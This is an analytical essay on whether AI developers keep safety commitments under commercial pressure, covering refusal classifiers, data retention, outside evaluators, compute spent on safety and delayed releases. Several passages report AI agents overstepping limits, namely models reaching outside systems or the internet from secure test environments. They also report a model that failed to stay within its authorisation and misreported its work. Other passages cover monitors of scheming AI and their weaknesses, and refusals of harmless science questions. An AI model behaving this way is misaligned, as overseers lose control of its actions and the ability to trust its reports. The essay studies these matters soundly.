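Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. They protested, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025 Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions. Users could now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". Adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. This would end a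 ban on adult content that dated from 2021, when OpenAI parted ways with Replika, a maker of chatbot companions.

There is a reasonable case for giving people this choice. OpenAI had already argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April update, that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Most people who liked GPT-4o were adults who came to no harm, and its sudden removal upset them. But OpenAI based the exception on who paid, and it reached the people most attached to the old model, who may include those most at risk from it. The safer model remained the default for everyone else.

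### Refusals and stored conversations

Business customers have more direct ways to object, and in 2026 they used them against two of Anthropic's safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, classifiers diverted requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had made these safeguards broader than it wanted so it could release the model sooner. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biology laboratory might find most of its work diverted.

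Anthropic also required 30-day storage of all conversations with models this capable. An attacker can split a crime into harmless-looking steps, using one account to map a company's network and another to write a script that tries passwords. A system that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the connection. Anthropic promised to log each time an employee looked at the stored data and not to train on it.

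Customers disliked both measures. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists refusals of harmless science questions, "onerous" data retention and the price among users' main complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had angered AI researchers by initially obscuring when it was applying safeguards. Data retention was the harder problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, whose rules restrict who may hold their clients' information. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that even Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Anthropic discussed the retention problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz counts it among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

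Anthropic gave way on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Users' medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The classifiers may have become more accurate, or Anthropic may have made them less cautious. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifiers still caught.

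Anthropic addressed the storage issue with a system it had designed with more than 100 customers. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring still searches the conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. It sends any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to see the data.

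This keeps much more of the original safeguard than Willing's headline suggests. A bank has strong reason to act on a warning that someone has stolen its passwords, but less reason to act firmly if the warning concerns one of its star employees. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it would connect the parts of an attack spread across several companies that each store their own data.

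The interim arrangement is a clearer concession, because it lets eligible customers use Fable without any data retention until the new system is ready. Anthropic had argued that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time", so by its own reasoning misuse by these customers is now harder to detect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* keeps the same terms for a later model, with 30-day storage as the default for everyone else. Competition probably contributed, since in August OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without storage, which gave dissatisfied customers an alternative.

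### Exceptions for vetted customers

A developer can also keep strict limits for the public and relax them for customers it has vetted. To find out whether attackers could exploit a flaw, a security team may need the model to write code that a classifier would block. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for approved users. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, according to CNA. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

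Tiered access lets a developer make exceptions for customers with good reasons, which is better than weakening the rule for everyone. It also means the developer has a new target to defend, which is its standard for who gets access. OpenAI planned to expand access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks from selected customers to all approved members of its programme for advanced security work. A sales team that can't change the public safeguards can still press for quicker approval of a large client, and each additional client has employees who could misuse the model or lose their passwords.

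### What a few large buyers could demand

A developer that depends on a few customers may find it hard to refuse them. In 2025 Anthropic's two largest customers each provided 12% of its revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together provided about a quarter. That was roughly $8 billion, or more than $1.6 billion each on average, so losing one of them would hurt Anthropic, though the company could survive it.

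Amazon and Google have more leverage over Anthropic. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through their cloud services, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) points out that they are also its investors, computing suppliers and rivals. If either wanted a safeguard changed because it put off cloud customers, Anthropic would have several reasons to listen, though there is no documented case of this.

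Customers also depend on AI developers. ITPro cites a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service. Customers have the most influence when they want the same thing, as they did over data storage. Anthropic's talks on that subject included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

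The demand that customers share is often for a lower price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, head of the appliance maker Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A customer who wants a lower bill has little reason to care whether the developer saves money on data centres or on safety monitoring.

### Customers who ask for more protection

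Procurement rules can raise a developer's safety targets as well as lower them. The banks that objected to storage wanted stronger protection of their clients' data, with control over custody, encryption and human access. Their demand made exposure of that data less likely, but it also made another kind of harm harder to detect.

Lawsuits have pushed developers more consistently towards caution. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful death suits and had begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm and alerting parents if their children planned to harm themselves. It also intended to estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted model. The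 suits were not the only cause of these changes, because OpenAI's head of safety systems was already presenting plans to protect vulnerable users in June, but they gave the company a financial reason to carry the plans out.

Insurers could have a similar effect, for instance by refusing to cover a hospital's chatbot until the developer had tested it for dangerous medical advice. There is little evidence so far that insurers have changed a frontier developer's targets. They are likely to have the most influence over losses common enough to price, and the least over the catastrophes that Anthropic has warned insurers might not cover.

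### Does the market reward safety?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued in a December 2025 WIRED interview that the market would reward safe AI. She reasoned that businesses were building AI into their daily work and would not choose a model that produced more fabricated information or harmful content than its competitor.

Anthropic's sales are consistent with her claim. For every $100 a group of its customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. During this period, Claude was one of only two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks in a Center for Countering Digital Hate test cited by The New Republic. But customers may have bought Claude because it writes good software, and few businesses lose anything when a chatbot refuses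 to plan an attack. Strict safeguards evidently didn't prevent rapid growth, but they may not have caused any of it. Anthropic itself told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

The argument works for some risks much better than for others, depending on who suffers the harm and whether the buyer would notice it.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Likely effect of buyers' choices |
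|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a company's files or invents figures in its accounts | The buyer, who soon notices | Strong demand for a safer model |
| A supplier leaks confidential data | The buyer and its clients | Strong demand, backed by regulation and contracts |
| A chatbot flatters a user or encourages dependence | The user, who may enjoy it at the time | Weak or perverse demand until complaints and lawsuits follow |
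| Someone uses a model to attack other companies | Mostly other companies, which may also be buyers | Mixed demand |
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | The public | Little demand, and complaints about refusals |

Suppose a biology classifier costs each of a developer's 10,000 business customers $5,000 a year in delayed work, or $50 million in total. The classifier also reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, which is worth $100 million a year on average, so society gains a net $50 million a year. But if the customers would suffer only 1% of the damage, they lose $50 million a year to save an average of $1 million, and they will prefer a rival that doesn't use a classifier. Even unselfish, well-informed customers can make this choice. Each might want every developer to use the classifier, but know that its own purchase has almost no effect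 on the danger.

Cybersecurity supports Amodei's argument better, because a large bank is a target as well as a customer. It gains if criminals can't use Claude against it, which may be why the banks helped Anthropic redesign its monitoring rather than pressing it to stop monitoring. No comparable group of buyers supports biological safeguards. A developer that keeps them when a rival refuses fewer questions must be doing so because of its own priorities or its fear of regulators and courts.

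## Do developers keep their published commitments?

The largest developers can show evidence of keeping most of the general promises they made to the White House in 2023. However, few have published safety frameworks precise enough for an outsider to check, and several have missed deadlines or changed a promise before it was due. Outside assessors have recently begun working with companies' internal data, but the companies decide who gets access and, to varying degrees, what the assessors can publish.

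### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024.

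The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise to protect unreleased model weights into cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

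OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, or about four. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

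Those zeros mean only that the researchers found no adequate document, so they don't prove that the companies broke their commitments. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements, and they have good reason not to, because describing how they detect insider threats could help thieves avoid detection. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

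A high score is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether a company changed anything as a result of its commitments. A company that already paid outsiders to report security flaws could earn a point by continuing to do so. It would have kept its promise, but the promise wouldn't have been a binding target, because keeping it required no sacrifice. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether it led them to change anything.

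### How much do safety frameworks promise?

It is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores twelve published frameworks on what they commit their companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic.

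The median framework scored 18%. A company that adopted the best version of each element in the twelve frameworks would score 54%. The table shows how such a gap can arise, using three invented companies and three equally weighted criteria.

| | Protection against theft | Outside audits | A named risk officer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Company B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 15% |
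| Company C | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Best of each | 60% | 45% | 60% | 55% |

In this example, the median of the three companies' scores is 20%. No company scores close to 55%, but each element needed to reach that score is already in at least one company's published commitments. The actual gap between 18% and 54% likewise means that most developers could promise much more by copying their rivals. It doesn't show that one company could easily keep all those promises at once.

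Part of the gap between 54% and a full score on the benchmark may come from judging a young industry by the standards of much older ones. Combining the best elements would give a score of 75% for governance, where a developer can copy committees and audits from other industries, but only 39% for analysing risk, where researchers are still working out the methods.

The vague wording of the frameworks is a more serious problem for outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for companies' own work on risk than for holding the companies to account. California law penalises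 a company for breaking its framework, but the researchers point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

These scores rate what developers promise, and the researchers list as a limitation that what developers do may differ. Anthropic has also replaced the framework that scored 34%.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The categories were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company earned an A in any category. Meta rose two places to fourth, xAI fell three to seventh,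 and the French developer Mistral came last.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. A count of breaches would leave out these changes, because a company that drops a promise before it falls due hasn't technically broken it.

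The graders used public data and information from the companies, but Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral told AFP that the index didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. This is a fair objection to measures that require a developer to monitor its users, since it can't do so once the model is on someone else's computer, but it is a weak reason for not testing a model before release. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so a developer might accept its ranking of companies but still think its grades are too harsh.

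### Late reports and disputed breaches

A promise with a date or a clear condition is easier to check. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without first defining the next level, ASL-4, although it had promised to do so in its 2023 policy. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds, and the new policy lacked such tests. Anthropic had therefore complied with the policy in force but had not done what it first promised. The change was missing from the main list of revisions on Anthropic's website but appeared in a marked-up copy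 of the policy.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental, but within days anyone could use the model for free. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaching commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. The company told TIME that it was fulfilling them.

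OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, and said the model was not a frontier model. Leaving out the report fits a reasonable reading of the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than those already available. xAI had less of an excuse for missing its own deadline. In its draft framework of February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months, but it took six and gave no public explanation when the deadline passed.

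In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, and that these were missing. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

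California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet, but a trial could reveal internal records that no scoring study has been able to use.

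### What public evidence leaves out

Most documented failures concern publications because outsiders notice when a report is late. They can't see whether staff skipped a safety test or ignored its result. In a study of published evidence, Larkfield, the invented developer, could get credit for pledging computing power even though it neglects that pledge. It would get none for waiting for its outside laboratory's results unless it published an account of the delay.

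A company can also score well while people disagree about whether it is behaving well. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that Anthropic led five of the six categories in the AI Safety Index, but that the graders criticised its "questionable military engagements". Press reports had linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used the technology, but that even its use in such a strike would not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept its promise about autonomous weapons, and a measure of whether companies keep their promises would not count the strike as a failure.

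### Outside reviews of Anthropic

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to have an outside party check about once a year whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review was not meant to assess whether those procedures improved safety, so Anthropic could pass it even if they did not (means–ends decoupling).

METR has reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's own risk reports. Anthropic decides what each report covers, but it has shown METR evidence that the public can't see. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, which saw the unredacted report, agreed with the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR (2026) also reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

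METR's next review was less favourable. In February 2026, Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, said that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR was criticising the argument, and did not claim that the risk was high. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response. An outside reviewer was able to publish an unfavourable judgement, which is some evidence against decoupling at Anthropic.

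Other developers have accepted more limited outside scrutiny. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models and internal information. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

#### METR's November report

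At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 investigating whether the company's research progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might limit it. The evaluators could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of how much work AI agents were doing. They also interviewed about 15 staff. The agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

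METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions to a report of about 100 pages removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

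METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said in interviews and informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's overall progress had accelerated far less.

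Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but it could also justify withholding most of the useful evidence about AI research. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

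METR's findings were relevant to one of Anthropic's promises, though METR did not audit whether the company was following its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said the same in a filing five days after the report, so METR's work may have influenced the company, but Anthropic also had its own analysis of the same data.

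#### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

McCandlish said that investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic announced the terms for those evaluators on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

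Anthropic says it can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better for the public than those of the November report, under which Anthropic could redact anything it had not already published.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations.

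Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic chose who would inspect it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody can veto its findings. METR reduces one conflict of interest by refusing payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although developers give it free use of their models. As of early December, there were no reports of findings from the embedded team.

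### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI has long let outsiders test its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Such tests can reveal a model's abilities, but not whether the company follows its own procedures.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI tried giving assessors deeper access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to disclose the redactions.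 They found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed a scope with each. Depending on the task, the assessors can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and talk to researchers.

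| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A four-month pilot, with restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
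| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, and is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A six-week assessment, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Publication can depend on the company's cooperation, as it does under Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are missing, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, though it can report that OpenAI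 declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has not yet done so, because the engagements are short and the evaluators can't use the company's Slack messages and may talk only to certain staff. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. The three have reason to resent the company, but the published terms support their complaint. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and describes the agreements as a first phase.

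METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI limited the first phase to a single training run, though METR can set its own priorities within it. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's task extremely narrow, but he thought the four collaborations were reasonable if they led to broader ones.

None of the four assessors had published findings by early December, when even the shortest assessment was still under way. Their reports may reveal a good deal about the safety of OpenAI's models, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

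## What have developers given up for safety?

Outside assessors have only begun to see how developers work, but how a company uses its chips, staff and time is also evidence of its operative goals, those it pursues in practice. Safety research is weak evidence of these goals if it runs on spare chips and delays nothing. It is stronger evidence if a product team wanted those chips, or if the research delayed a launch and a rival launched first as a result.

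### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The 20% of computing power that OpenAI pledged that month was for this team. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

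The refusals are better evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge than the missing 20% is, because the pledge set no yearly amounts over its four years and didn't cover computing power bought after July 2023. Suppose the promised share came to 20 units, spent at five a year, and OpenAI used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that. It would keep its promise exactly, even though safety research's share of the total would fall from 20% in the first year to 10%, 5% and then 2.5%. OpenAI's computing power has grown so fast that it may already have spent the promised amount on safety research, but it has published no figures that would show whether it has.

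Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work, including alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% in research that AI agents ran. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic considered both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

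The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing only, and the company also uses a great deal of computing to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on answering customers' requests in 2025. In those proportions, 6% of research computing would be about 3.6% of the total. The true figure for July 2026 may be lower, since sales had grown enormously by then. But the 6% probably leaves out the computing used by safeguards that run on customers' conversations.

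Safety's small share of computing is still worth a lot of money. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. If research still took 60% of that and safety 6% of the research, safety work used at least $260 million of computing in six months. This is a rough estimate because it applies one week's figure to half a year.

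A low share also doesn't prove that a company neglects safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A large team of interpretability researchers might therefore use very little computing. The share of researchers who work on safety would be a useful second figure, but it isn't one of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, and the trend should be more informative than the first week's figures. The company expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

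Someone also has to decide what counts as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies couldn't get round by relabelling their work. They concluded that the boundary was too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and preferred to class harmless work as capability research than to let work that speeds up AI pass as something else. Anthropic's rule for evenly balanced projects follows the same principle. But Anthropic decides which projects are evenly balanced, and a team that makes a model follow instructions better could argue that its work is either safety or capability research.

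OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published comparable figures for the share of their resources that goes to safety. In November OpenAI released perplexity scores for its base models, which measure how well the models predict text. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that this was more than Anthropic had shared. The scores help outsiders track how fast OpenAI's models are improving, and publishing them gave competitors useful information, but they don't show how much OpenAI spends on safety.

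In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing by purpose and let auditors check the totals. In their invented example, a company that slows down cuts capability research from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean percentage points, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share, so these audits would be much better at detecting a big cut in capability research than a small rise in safety research.

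### Delays and withheld models

Anthropic gave up an early launch in 2022. It finished training the first Claude that summer but held it back for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* estimates the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway. He told the magazine the choice was "not totally clear-cut".

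In 2026 Anthropic made a similar choice about Mythos, releasing it only to a limited group in April because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog hostile to Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments during the summer, after its models accessed outside systems in tests.

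OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own agents. The September pause began after an agent reached the internet from a secure environment. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. That decision may have been a larger sacrifice than the pause, because OpenAI gave up whatever it had already spent on the training. Separately, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what kind of work it had done.

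Meta has disclosed much less. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

By November Anthropic had also paused the general release of some newer models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying holding models back had led to "costly delays". The table lists these episodes and two measures he announced or explained on 30 November.

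| Episode in 2026 | Length | Stated reason | Estimated cost | What kept shipping | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Other Claude models | They could see that it was not on general sale, but not when it was ready |
| Anthropic suspends some cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, by its own account | Models had accessed outside systems during tests | No figure | Existing Claude models | Only from Anthropic's disclosures |
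| OpenAI pauses part of its reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Stricter controls were needed after the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in | No figure | Existing models, then Astra from 3 September | No published check of the pause |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced | An agent had reached the internet | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | A model released on 22 September, then GPT-6 Cyber in November | No published check of the pause |
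| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, with no new date announced | It did not stay reliably within its authority | No figure | GPT-6 Astra | They could see that it was missing, but not the test results |
| Meta delays a Muse model | No published length | Safety and security concerns | No figure | Earlier Muse models | Only from Meta's statement |
| Anthropic pauses general release of some newer models | Until protections against misuse improve | Safeguards must keep up with abilities | "Costly delays", with no figure | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November | They could see which models were on sale, but not which were ready |
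| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of model weights, and alignment | No figure | All its products | The original date was not public |
| Anthropic adopts a waiting period before new models help build later ones | 14 days for each new frontier model | To slow recursive self-improvement | No figure | All its products | No published check |

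In every case the company kept selling other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. A company can reasonably sell a model it considers safe while holding back one it doesn't, though critics treat this as hypocrisy. More importantly, these releases make a delay cheaper, because customers still have something new to buy when one model slips. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus, which describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of models as inherent to staying at the frontier.

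### The six-week delay

Anthropic has twice disclosed that it delayed pretraining a new frontier model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic said it had put this stage off for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company listed this among its risk factors and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

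On 30 November Amodei described the same delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January". StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the full passage. By then Anthropic's two main purposes for the delay were to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. WPXI reported that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

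The accounts are compatible, because six weeks is more than a month and a company may have several reasons for a decision. But the reported prospectus account doesn't mention alignment, which is prominent in the essay. Anthropic may have widened the project during November, or emphasised different parts of it to investors and the public. It presented the delay to investors as a threat to revenue, while Amodei presented it to the public as proof that Anthropic was acting on its principles.

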